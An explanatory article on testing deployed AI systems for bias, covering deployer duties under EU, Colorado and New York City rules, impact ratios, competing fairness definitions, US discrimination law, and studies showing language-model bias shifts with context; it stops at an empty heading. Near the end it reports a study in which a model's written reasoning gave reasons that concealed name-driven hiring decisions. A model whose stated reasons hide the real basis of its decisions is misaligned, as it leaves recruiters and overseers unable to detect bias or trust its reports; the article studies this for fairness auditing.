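# Testing Deployed AI Systems for Bias and Deciding Whether the Risk Is Acceptable

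## What it means to test a deployed system for bias

Testing a deployed AI system for bias means measuring whether it treats groups of people differently in the setting where an organisation uses it. Much of the work is counting, such as how many men and how many women applied for a job and how many of each got an interview, or how many borrowers in each group paid the higher rate. Somebody then has to decide whether the organisation will keep the system, change it or switch it off.

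Employers can now rank job applications with language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. Lenders use AI to price loans, and companies of all kinds use it to answer customers. Emory and Grossman (2026) point out in *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI ‘Bias’ for Legal Practice* that existing employment and fair-lending law applies to AI systems that make decisions. Newer rules add duties specific to automated tools. For example, the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit, a documented check for gaps between groups, within the past year.

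"Bias" itself has several rival meanings, but a test can begin with the plainest of them, a difference in how groups fare.

### Developers and deployers

A developer builds an AI system, and a deployer uses one in its own work. The EU's AI Act uses the term "provider" instead of "developer". The European Commission's *Article 3*, which lists the Act's definitions, defines a provider as anyone who develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. It defines a deployer as anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

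*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the payments company Klarna, whose customer assistant runs on OpenAI's models. OpenAI is the provider and Klarna the deployer. In hiring, there may also be a vendor that licenses a general model, turns it into a screening product and sells that to employers. A deployer that heavily modifies a model may also become a provider under the AI Act, with a provider's duties.

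The developer knows a good deal that the deployer does not. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which covers decisions from 1 January 2027, requires developers of tools for hiring, lending and similar decisions to give deployers the intended uses and known harmful ones, the categories of training data, the known limitations, and instructions for monitoring and human review. Developers must also give notice of material updates. An employer needs all of this information, but a developer could provide it without knowing who applied for the employer's jobs last month, what score the employer treats as a pass, or whether anyone reads the applications that fall below it.

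Those missing facts matter because, as Raman and colleagues argue, fairness depends on the population a system affects, the decision it informs and how an organisation uses it in its routines. In one of their examples, speech recognition makes more errors with speakers of African American Vernacular English. A developer can measure that in a laboratory, but the effect on a defendant depends on whether a court relies on the transcript as its official record. Tests before release also rest on assumptions about who will use a system and how, so they can miss failures that appear only in a new setting or among people absent from the test data. The paper explains why a developer's clean result cannot replace a local one, but it is an argument based on earlier studies and does not measure how often such results turn out wrong when a customer uses the system.

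Emory and Grossman make the same point with a die weighted to land on six. A gambler who secretly uses it in a game is cheating, but students can use the same die without wronging anyone if their teacher has promised better grades for rolling sixes by any creative means.

Governments have begun to write this division of labour into their rules. In Australia, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 6* tells government agencies that buy off-the-shelf AI to make sure it gives fair outcomes in the setting where they will use it, and says testing matters most where the supplier's documentation is limited. Under the AI Act, the European Commission's *Article 26* will require deployers of "high-risk" systems to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it runs and keep its logs for at least six months. Deployers who control the input data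 must also ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* announcement gives a new date of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* includes hiring tools in this group.

Colorado's law also divides fault between developer and deployer when a decision is unlawfully discriminatory, according to how much each contributed to the discrimination. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, configured or contracted for. An employer that decides on its own to screen résumés with a general chatbot therefore may not be able to share liability with the chatbot's maker.

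### The parts of an operating context

The operating context is everything around a system in one actual use. For example, an employer might buy a screening tool that runs on a language model. The tool scores every application, and those that reach a certain score go to a recruiter, who decides whom to interview.

| Part of the context | In the hypothetical employer's screening |
|---|---|
| People | Those who apply for this job, with their particular mix of ages, schools, careers and first languages |
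| Task | Sorting applications for one post by how well each fits the job |
| Instructions | The written directions to the model, such as "prefer two years of customer service" |
| Cut-off score | The score an application needs to reach the recruiter |
| Human review | What the recruiter reads, and whether the recruiter can rescue an application below the cut-off |
| Consequences | What a rejected applicant loses, and whether they can appeal or apply again |

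In the AI Act, a system's "intended purpose" includes "the specific context and conditions of use" that the developer (the Act's "provider") has specified. But the developer writes that description before the system is deployed, and writes it for all customers at once. The employer in the table chose the cut-off, may well have edited the instructions, and attracted these applicants with its own advertisement. It can change any of these without the developer knowing.

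Human review is the easiest part for organisations to overstate. In Colorado, review is "meaningful" only if the reviewer is trained, has the authority to override the decision, looks at the primary evidence, knows the main factors behind the output and does not accept that output by default. A recruiter who clicks "confirm" on a column of rejections does not meet these requirements.

Which rules apply also depends on how much weight the employer gives the score. New York City's rule covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The rule doesn't cover an employer that treats the score as one of five equal factors. Colorado's law still could, because it requires only that the output be a more than trivial factor that affects the outcome.

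### Measuring the gap

A protected characteristic is a trait on which the law restricts unequal treatment. The Australian agency's examples are age, disability, race, sex, intersex status, gender identity and sexual orientation. These lists vary between countries, and a required test may not cover every characteristic on the local list. The minimum audit in New York City covers sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of them, so an employer could complete it without checking for bias by age or disability.

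Suppose the employer receives 1,000 applications, 600 from group A and 400 from group B, where A and B differ in one protected characteristic. The tool advances 180 applications from A and 92 from B.

| Group | Applications | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 180 | 30% | 1.00 |
| B | 400 | 92 | 23% | 0.77 |

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who get the favourable decision. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. For group B that is 0.23 ÷ 0.30, or 0.77. This is slightly below the 0.80 threshold in the four-fifths rule, a common rule of thumb in American employment practice.

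New York City's rule has the same two formulas. The city took them from federal guidelines on employee selection. SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) reports that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has approved a rule to rescind those guidelines, but the city's own text gives the full arithmetic. Each group's rate is divided by the highest group's rate, so no ratio can exceed 1 and nobody has to choose a reference group in advance. In one of the city's invented examples, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", Hispanic or Latino applicants have the highest rate and white applicants have a ratio of 0.58.

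That example uses a variant of the formula. When a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the city's auditors compute each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group that scores above the median of the whole sample, and then compare the rates. This is convenient because it doesn't require choosing a cut-off, but it only measures the gap between groups at the median. The hypothetical employer advances 272 of 1,000 applications, so its cut-off is well above the median, and the gap there could be wider or narrower.

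A disparity is any measured difference between groups, before anyone has judged its cause or its fairness. The same disparity can look quite different depending on how it is reported. The tool advanced 30% of group A and 23% of group B, a gap of 7 percentage points. The impact ratio, which is B's rate divided by A's, is 0.77. The tool rejected 70% of A and 77% of B, so B's rejection rate is only 1.1 times A's. If the tool had advanced just 3% of A and 2.3% of B, the impact ratio would still be 0.77, but the gap would be less than one point. It helps to report a head count beside the ratio. In this case, 92 people from group B advanced, 28 fewer than the 120 who would have advanced at group A's rate.

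When a group is small, a single result can change its ratio substantially. In the city's worked example of a résumé screener, 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women advance, giving a ratio of 0.79. If one more had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.90. Auditors may exclude a group from the ratio calculations if it makes up less than 2% of the data, as this one does, but they must explain why and still publish its numbers. Significance tests address the same problem more generally by estimating how easily chance alone could produce a gap of a given size.

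### Three questions

An organisation that tests a system for bias needs to find out whether there is a gap between groups in this particular use of the system, how any gap affects the people it disadvantages and the organisation itself, and whether the risk that remains after safeguards are in place is acceptable.

For the hypothetical employer, the answer to the first question looks like yes, at least in this batch of applications. The second question is still open, because a ratio of 0.77 doesn't show what caused the difference or how much harm it does. Perhaps fewer applicants from group B had the experience the job needs, or perhaps the model marks down a way of writing that is more common among them. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and an impact ratio measures neither. Suppose two employers both have the figures in the table. At one, a recruiter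 reads every application below the cut-off and puts the good ones back in. The other sends an automatic rejection and bars the applicant from applying again for a year. The people in group B are much worse off at the second employer, which probably also has more to fear from a lawsuit.

Whether the remaining gap is acceptable depends on facts that counts of past decisions don't show, such as whether the job requires what the tool rewards, and whether a different cut-off or tool would find equally good staff with a smaller gap. If one would, even a modest gap is hard to defend. A larger gap may be defensible if it comes from a skill the job requires and the employer has looked properly for a better way to test that skill.

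A system can still be biased if the answer to the first question is "no". The Australian agency describes a cancer-detection device that is 90% accurate across a whole dataset but performs badly for a minority of patients. The same problem can occur with selection rates. Men and women may advance at equal rates overall while older women do much worse than everyone else, and an employer that compares only men with women will miss this.

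## What counts as bias

The impact ratio of 0.77 means that the employer's tool advances people from group B less often than people from group A. Someone who calls the tool biased may mean something else, for instance that it overlooks good applicants from group B, or that a high score is less reliable for applicants from group B. To tell these complaints apart, the employer has to know which of its 1,000 applicants were qualified. Suppose experienced staff reread every application and judge 300 people in group A and 160 in group B to be qualified.

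| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 300 | 160 |
| Qualified and advanced | 150 | 70 |
| Unqualified applicants | 300 | 240 |
| Unqualified and advanced | 30 | 22 |
| All advanced | 180 | 92 |

### Five notions of bias

Data scientists also use "bias" for tendencies that have nothing to do with groups of people. *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI ‘Bias’ for Legal Practice* gives the example of autocorrect, which works only because it favours "the" over "teh". The five notions here all concern how a system treats people.

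The plainest is unequal selection rates. A tool is free of this kind of bias if

Pr(advanced | A) = Pr(advanced | B)

where "Pr" means probability and the upright bar means "given", so the left-hand side is group A's selection rate. Researchers call this condition statistical parity or demographic parity. The employer's tool misses it, at 30% against 23%.

A tool can also make mistakes more often with one group than with another. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, define a condition called "equalized odds", which rules this out:

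Pr(advanced | qualified, A) = Pr(advanced | qualified, B)

Pr(advanced | unqualified, A) = Pr(advanced | unqualified, B)

The true positive rate is the share of qualified people who advance, which is 50% for group A (150 of 300) and 44% for group B (70 of 160). The remaining 50% of qualified people in A and 56% in B are false negatives, people the tool should have advanced but didn't. The false positive rate is the share of unqualified people who advance, which is 10% for A and 9% for B. Hardt and colleagues also define a weaker condition, "equal opportunity", which compares only the true positive rates.

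Then there is the meaning of a score. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls a score well calibrated if people with the same score are equally likely to have the predicted outcome, whichever group they belong to:

Pr(qualified | score s, A) = Pr(qualified | score s, B), for every score s

An employer with a single cut-off can make a rougher check by comparing precision, the share of advanced applicants who are qualified. It is 83% for group A (150 of 180) and 76% for group B (70 of 92). This gap doesn't prove that the score is badly calibrated. Chouldechova points out that even a well-calibrated score can give unequal precision at a cut-off if the scores are spread differently in each group. For example, group B's advanced applicants may cluster just above the cut-off while many of group A's are far above it.

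Some people mean by bias that a system treats two otherwise identical cases differently. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, write the opposite condition, which they call anti-classification, as

d(x) = d(x′) whenever x and x′ differ only in protected characteristics

where x and x′ are two people's details and d is the decision. A tool that never sees an applicant's sex passes automatically. That makes the condition easy to meet and weak, since, as Hardt and colleagues note, other details can give the protected characteristic away. Counterfactual fairness is a more demanding version. Lecture notes from the University of Toronto explain it as asking whether the decision would change if someone switched only the person's protected characteristic and held their own choices fixed. There is also a version for people who are merely similar, known as individual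 fairness, which *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) traces to work by Dwork and colleagues in 2012. It requires somebody to decide which applicants count as similar. The employer's table is no help with any of these. It would have to run the same application through the tool twice, perhaps with a different name on it.

Finally, a system's output can demean or stereotype people. Maghool and Ceravolo (2026), in *The Gold in Bias*, distinguish "allocative" harms, which arise in systems that make decisions, from "representational" harms, which arise in systems that generate content. Suppose the employer's tool also writes a short summary of each applicant, and describes women as helpful and men with similar records as ambitious. The tool could do this even if it advanced men and women at the same rate. There is no standard formula for measuring this kind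 of bias. Reviewers can compare the number of demeaning summaries for each group, but they first have to agree on what is demeaning.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) defines disparate treatment as intentional harm based on race, sex, disability or another protected trait. Disparate impact is disproportionate and unjustified harm to a group from a policy that looks neutral, regardless of intent. An employer that sets its screening tool to favor men commits disparate treatment. If the tool instead favors applicants without career gaps, and so advances fewer women, the employer may be liable for disparate impact unless it can justify the preference.

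The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Corbett-Davies and Goel recount that the company had required a high-school diploma for promotion since 1955, which drastically limited how many black employees were eligible. The Court found that the requirement had little to do with job performance and that the company's reason for adopting it didn't matter.

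A claimant today has to identify a specific practice and show that it causes a substantial gap between groups. The employer can answer that the practice is related to the job and necessary to the business, but the claimant can still win by proving that a less discriminatory alternative would meet the same need. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a stockroom that hires only people at least six feet tall, which excludes far more women than men. The employer may have a good reason, such as high shelves, but it could meet the same need by buying step stools.

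The legal definitions of bias don't exactly match the statistical ones. A disparate-impact claim starts with unequal selection rates but needs more than that to succeed. Neither legal definition includes error rates or the meaning of a score, although an employer defending a gap in selection rates would want to know about both. A language model that scores the same résumé lower under a woman's name treats identical cases differently, but a claimant may struggle to show the intent that disparate treatment requires if the employer neither wanted this nor knew about it.

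An employer can also commit disparate treatment while trying to avoid disparate impact. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a city had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because pass rates differed by race. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters who sued, because the city lacked strong evidence that the exam was unjustified. An employer that gave group B a lower cut-off to close its gap could face a similar objection. Federal agencies have turned against the disparate-impact doctrine since 2025, and Zheliabovskii (2026) reports the Justice Department's latest challenge in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*. But Congress wrote the doctrine into the employment statute in 1991.

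### Where the seven-point gap comes from

The gap arose partly because a smaller share of B applicants were qualified and partly because the tool is worse at recognising the ones who were. The base rate, meaning the share of a group that is qualified, is 50% in group A and 40% in group B.

To separate the two causes, the employer can calculate how many group B applicants the tool would have advanced at group A's rates. It would have advanced 50% of the 160 qualified B applicants (80 people) and 10% of the 240 unqualified ones (24 people), for a total of 104, or 26% of group B. The different shares of qualified people therefore account for 4 points of the gap, the drop from 30% to 26%. The other 3 points come from the tool's poorer recognition of qualified B applicants. Those 3 points amount to 12 people, of whom 10 were qualified and 2 would have advanced by mistake. If 104 people had advanced,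 the impact ratio would have been 0.87, which is above four-fifths.

The split depends slightly on where the calculation starts. If the employer keeps the tool's actual rates for group B and supposes that half the group had been qualified, B's selection rate would be about 26.5%, and each cause would account for roughly 3.5 points. Either way, the calculation assumes that the staff's ratings are accurate. If the staff underrated people from group B, some of the apparent difference in qualifications is bias in the ratings.

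The 4 points also follow from a simple formula. When both groups face the same error rates, the gap in selection rates is the difference in base rates multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates:

(0.50 − 0.40) × (0.50 − 0.10) = 0.04

The second bracket measures how well the tool distinguishes qualified people from unqualified ones, so a better tool widens this part of the gap. A perfect tool would advance all 300 qualified people in group A and all 160 in group B, giving selection rates of 50% and 40% and an impact ratio of exactly 0.80. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) also finds that the conflict between equal selection rates and equal error rates disappears when the base rates are equal. When they differ, a tool can have both only if it advances unqualified people at the same rate as qualified ones.

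### Why no tool can satisfy every notion

Suppose the developer fixes the recognition problem, so that the tool advances 50% of qualified people and 10% of unqualified people in both groups. Someone can still complain that the result means less for group B. Precision depends on the base rate p as well as on the error rates:

precision = (p × true positive rate) ÷ (p × true positive rate + (1 − p) × false positive rate)

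The share of selected applicants who are qualified is 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.05), or 83%, for group A and 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.06), or 77%, for group B. The tool's error rates are the same in both groups, but a larger share of group B's applicants are unqualified, so a larger share of those it selects from group B are unqualified too.

Chouldechova rearranges the same relationship to give the false positive rate:

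false positive rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × true positive rate

To raise group B's precision to 83% while still advancing half of its qualified applicants, the tool would have to cut B's false positive rate from 10% to 6.7%, advancing 16 unqualified applicants instead of 24. Unqualified applicants in group A would then be more likely to advance than those in group B. If the tool kept B's false positive rate at 10%, reaching 83% precision would require it to advance 75% of B's qualified applicants, compared with 50% of A's.

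US courts use a score called COMPAS to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the high-risk label was equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova examined data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County and found that both were right. Because 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended, a score whose high-risk label was equally accurate for both groups had to have different error rates for each.

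Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related result for scores that estimate a probability. They set three conditions. Within each group, a score of 0.7 should mean that 70% of the people with that score are qualified. Qualified people should have the same average score in both groups, and so should unqualified people. The employer's base rates are enough to show the problem. If the scores mean what they claim, they must average 0.5 across group A and 0.4 across group B. Call the average score of qualified people q and that of unqualified people u. Then:

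0.5q + 0.5u = 0.5

0.4q + 0.6u = 0.4

The conditions can all be met only if prediction is perfect (q = 1 and u = 0) or the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that even approximately meeting the conditions requires being close to one of these two cases, and that the result applies to human judges as much as to software.

*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) finds that a calibrated system can equalise one kind of error across groups, such as false negatives. However, no method of doing so beats randomising some of an existing system's predictions, which means ignoring information about some people.

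Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, trace these conflicts to research on educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s. They prove that when base rates differ, a useful but imperfect score can satisfy at most one of equal selection rates, equal error rates and equal meaning, if the rates must match at every possible cut-off. They also prove that passing a finite list of such tests never certifies a system as fair, because whenever the groups' data differ, some further test will detect a difference. This second result is less alarming than it sounds, because it counts any difference in the data as a potential failure, and an employer need not think that every such difference wrongs somebody.

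An organisation therefore has to choose which notion matters most. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that the answer depends on whether breaking a condition leaves one group worse off. They describe a recommendation system in which badly calibrated scores leave one group worse off, and another case in which they don't. So an argument that holds for courts may not apply to employers.

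### Hiring

Chouldechova considers equal selection rates well suited to hiring and university admissions, where equal proportions may be desirable or legally required. Equal selection rates are also practical to check, because an employer knows whom it advanced but rarely learns whether the people it rejected would have done the job well. Nor does the check depend on anyone's opinion of who is qualified.

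Hardt and colleagues object that an employer could satisfy the condition by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. The hypothetical employer could reach 30% in both groups by advancing 28 more unqualified people from group B. No qualified B applicant would benefit, and the recruiter would soon notice the difference in quality. The condition would also rule out the perfect tool.

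Equal opportunity avoids both problems. It focuses on the 10 qualified B applicants who would have advanced at group A's rate, and they have the clearest grievance. But it relies on the ratings. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* describes a study by Sariola and colleagues (2026) that resampled hiring data to equalise the base rates. The usual measures then indicated parity, but data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10%.

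The case for equal meaning is weaker in hiring. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that people don't regard poor calibration as unfair bias in ordinary hiring without algorithms. Kleinberg and colleagues give a reason to care about calibration anyway. If a decision-maker knows that a score means different things for different groups, they have an incentive to treat those groups differently. For example, a recruiter who sees that 83% of the A applicants and only 76% of the B applicants are qualified may start to discount everyone from group B.

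This employer can compute selection rates from its own records, so they are a sensible first check. A gap in true positive rates is better evidence that the tool itself is at fault.

### Lending

Hardt and colleagues favour equal opportunity in lending, which means that people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. They argue that this standard also shifts the burden of poor predictions from the disadvantaged group to the lender, giving the lender a reason to collect better data.

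Corbett-Davies and Goel disagree, and would have the lender estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one cut-off to everyone. Error rates will then usually differ between groups, even if every individual estimate is right. Suppose most good borrowers in group A are obviously safe, while many good borrowers in group B have middling scores. A single cut-off will turn away a larger share of B's good borrowers. The lender could equalise the error rates with a separate cut-off for each group, but then it would refuse one person and accept another with the same risk.

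Calibration is a weak safeguard, though it is appealing where the score sets the price, because a score that overstates one group's risk makes its members pay too much. Corbett-Davies and Goel show the weakness with redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to people in minority neighbourhoods. A bank could look only at the neighbourhood and give everyone in one district a 20% risk of default. If 20% of the residents in each group do default, the score is perfectly calibrated, but a resident with a high income and an excellent credit history still gets refused because the bank chose to ignore both.

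Equal selection rates also have some support. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that different lending standards for different groups might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run. This argument is about what lending should achieve, so a lender can't settle it by measuring its model's accuracy.

### Medical triage

A triage system sorts patients by how urgently they need care, and its worst mistake is to send a seriously ill person to the back of the queue. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look. It argues that a score must be calibrated to be usable at all when a doctor reads it with a single threshold in mind. Equal selection rates are hard to defend when a disease is more common in one group, since they would require overlooking sick people in that group or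 treating healthy people in the other.

Both of the stronger definitions of bias have problems. A hospital can lower one group's false negative rate by marking more of its members as urgent, which makes other patients wait longer. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) points out that equal error rates make the system's results more informative for one group than for another. A doctor could then no longer read "urgent" the same way for every patient.

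Whether a score is calibrated depends on which groups the hospital checks. Loi and Heitz imagine 100 released prisoners with a score of 0.8, of whom 80 reoffend, so the score looks accurate. But if 81 of the prisoners are men and 80 of those men reoffend, then none of the 19 women do. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) bases a general objection on the fact that every person belongs to many groups. A score that means the same thing for men and women may not mean the same thing for older and younger women.

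Requiring identical results for identical cases can do harm in medicine if it means a system must ignore sex or age. Corbett-Davies and Goel give a parallel from criminal justice, where women are less likely to commit a future violent crime than men with similar records. A score that ignores sex therefore exaggerates the risk that women pose, so Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women. The same problem arises in medicine when a symptom signals a different level of danger in men and women. Demeaning output can also do harm. If a system's notes describe one group's pain as exaggerated, a nurse who believes them may treat those patients less urgently.

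### Fraud detection

When a bank's system wrongly flags a customer for fraud, that customer may lose access to their money. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues for equal false positive rates across groups in decisions to detain people, because each false positive means detaining someone who would not have offended. A frozen account is a milder harm, but the same argument applies to fraud detection.

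Because fraud is rare, it is much harder than in hiring to have both equal error rates and a flag that means the same thing in each group. Suppose 1 customer in 500 commits fraud in one group and 1 in 1,000 in another, and in both groups the system catches 80% of fraudsters and wrongly flags 1% of honest customers. About 14% of flagged customers in the higher-fraud group are fraudsters, against 7% in the other. The bank could make these percentages equal by halving the false positive rate in the lower-fraud group. Honest customers in the higher-fraud group would then be twice as likely as those in the other group to have their accounts frozen, because of what other people in their group had done.

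The false positive rate is an awkward measure of fairness because it can fall without anyone being treated better. If a system flags 20 of 1,000 honest customers, the rate is 2%. Adding 1,000 honest customers with dormant accounts that never trigger a flag lowers it to 1%, but the same 20 people still have frozen accounts. Long (2020) goes further in *Fairness in machine learning*, arguing that equality of false positive rates doesn't track anything about fairness.

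Hedden (2021) reaches a similar conclusion in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, which examines eleven statistical conditions and argues that none of them, except perhaps calibration, is necessary for fairness. The argument uses an algorithm that predicts coin tosses from each coin's known chance of landing heads. No other method could predict better, and who holds the coin doesn't affect the prediction. But the algorithm will make more errors in one room than in another if the first has more coins with nearly even odds. Hedden allows that unequal error rates may still be evidence of unfairness. A reply published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute agrees that the conditions aren't necessary for every system, but argues that the coin example doesn't apply to most automated decision systems in use today and that the conditions may be necessary for some of them. The coins' chances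 are known, but a bank doesn't know each customer's true chance of committing fraud, so if its system flags honest people in one group more often, the bank can't assume that the difference is harmless.

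## Why the operating context changes the result

An employer that asks a vendor about bias may get a result from somewhere else, such as an audit of another customer's hiring or a score on a benchmark, which is a standard set of questions that anyone can put to any model. The argument for testing again in the employer's own setting has four steps:

1. A bias test measures what a system does with particular inputs, particular instructions and a particular cut-off.
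2. Those things differ from one organisation to the next.
3. Changing them can change the gap between groups, or even reverse it.
4. Nobody can reliably work out the new gap from the old one.

Barcomb, Licorish and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Fair is Software Fairness Testing?* that organisations differ in more than their applicants and instructions. Most test data, group categories and fairness measures come from Western settings. This is a position paper with no new measurements, but an American benchmark's racial categories would clearly be of little use to an employer in Osaka.

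Changing the cut-off can also change the gap. The hypothetical employer's tool advances 30% of group A and 23% of group B. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, group A's average is about a fifth of a standard deviation above group B's, and the employer can calculate the gap at other cut-offs.

| Cut-off | Group A advanced | Group B advanced | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
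| Lenient | 50% | 41.5% | 0.83 |
| The employer's own | 30% | 23% | 0.77 |
| Strict | 10% | 6.7% | 0.67 |

The model and the applicants are the same in every row, yet the tool passes the four-fifths rule at the lenient cut-off and fails it badly at the strict one. A vendor whose other customers shortlist half their applicants could truthfully report a selection-rate ratio of 0.83.

But the employer could have predicted this change from the scores. If every change of setting were this predictable, the employer could run one good test and calculate the results for other settings from its scores. The argument therefore depends on whether the effects of changing the task or the wording of the instructions are just as predictable, which researchers have tested on language models.

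### Abstract tests and realistic tasks

In an early comparison, *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) tested seven models from the Llama 2 and Flan-PaLM families for bias about gender and jobs. In one exercise, the model read a sentence about, say, a physician and a secretary and decided which of them "he" or "she" referred to. In another, it continued a phrase such as "accountant is", and the researchers compared the probabilities of male and female words. They used these exercises for three abstract tests, which measured how closely a model followed job stereotypes, how far it was from treating men and women evenly, and whether it leaned towards men overall.

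The researchers then calculated the same three measures for writing that people might actually ask for: bedtime stories about a child who grows up to do a certain job, short profiles of imaginary users of a product, and exercises for English learners.

Among the three Llama 2 models, the middle-sized one was the least biased on all three abstract tests. On the realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons (three measures on each of three tasks), fewer than the roughly three expected by chance. The Flan-PaLM models showed a similar pattern. Results also differed among the realistic tasks, so a publisher that had tested a model's bedtime stories for bias would have learned little about bias in its language exercises.

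Nine comparisons among three sizes of one model are thin evidence, and the models are now several generations old. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, found a related problem in 13 newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They used two established benchmarks and changed only the layout of the questions. The 22 versions combined 11 ways of presenting the answer choices with having the model answer either before or after giving its reasons. For a typical model and topic, layout accounted for 55% to 90% of the variation in the bias score, depending on the measure. The rest was chance variation between repeated runs.

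Some of their numbers sound worse than they are. They report that one model's most biased score on a topic was 57 times its least biased one, with the opposite sign. But the two scores were 0.122 and −0.002 on a scale where 0 means no bias, so the ratio is large only because the second score is almost zero. The rankings are a bigger problem for buyers, who mainly want a benchmark to compare models. Models routinely moved between the top and the bottom of the rankings when only the layout changed.

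*Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) tested models with added context that had no logical bearing on the question, and their biases changed anyway. In a substantial share of cases, the changes were too irregular for a developer to correct with a single fixed adjustment, and the paper recommends evaluating each context separately. This directly supports testing a system in its own operating context, at least for the abstract questions that the paper used.

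### Résumé screening

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) provides the closest evidence to the hypothetical employer's situation. Karvonen and Marks took 111 real information technology résumés, gave each one names and pronouns that suggested a Black or White man or woman, and asked several models whether to interview the candidate. Since nothing else in the résumé changed, any difference in interview rates came from the name or pronoun. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four smaller models whose inner workings researchers can examine.

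Every prompt also contained one of four instructions against bias. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal. Another warned of legal consequences and prohibited both penalising and favouring historically disadvantaged groups. A third told the model to check its assessment for hidden assumptions, and the longest set out principles of equal opportunity over several paragraphs.

With a bare prompt, the instructions worked, and the racial gap was close to zero. Then the researchers added material a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its locations and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's text, the three commercial models showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points. The gap for Mistral Small, one of the open models, rose from 2 points to 11. Asking the commercial models to explain their reasoning before answering made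 the gap disappear, but the gap returned when the prompt also said to accept only candidates in about the top 10%. The largest gap, averaged over the four instructions, was 12 points, and with some individual instructions it reached 15.

The gaps always favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The researchers deleted the language about diversity in Meta's text, the most obvious possible cause, and the gaps stayed about the same. They also appeared with text from General Motors and Palantir. An employer could therefore have guessed the direction of any gap in its own setting, but not whether there would be one or how large it would be.

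Removing the names would not have solved the problem. In another test, Karvonen and Marks used anonymised résumés and added one line saying the candidate belonged to a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly White (Georgetown or Emory). Models favoured the candidates from the historically Black colleges. The researchers acknowledge that an employer can infer more than race from a candidate's college, but the gap shrank when they suppressed the models' internal representation of race, which suggests that race was at least part of the cause.

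The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias either. Manual searches and searches by another model found no mention of race or gender in it. Claude 4 Sonnet reached different decisions on 63 résumés when only the demographic signal changed, and it never mentioned that signal. In one pair, "Tamika Williams" got an interview and "Todd Baker" did not. The model cited the same weaknesses in both, a background in government work and an unpolished résumé. It described Williams's skills as transferable and concluded that Baker probably wasn't among the top candidates, and a recruiter who read only one of these explanations would have found it reasonable.

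Karvonen and Marks found a remedy that carried over from one setting to another. They compared a model's internal activity on texts about different groups to find the directions in which it varied with race and gender. While the model read a résumé, they moved its activity to the midpoint along those directions. This usually cut the gaps to under 1 point and always to under 2.5, even though the texts used to find the directions were artificial and looked nothing like the résumés. Some aspects of bias are therefore common to different settings. But the method needs access to a model's inner workings, which an employer that rents a commercial model doesn't have.

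The experiment was still simpler than real hiring. The prompts had no detailed job descriptions, the résumés came from one field, and the tests covered only two racial groups and two genders.

### Tests of newer models

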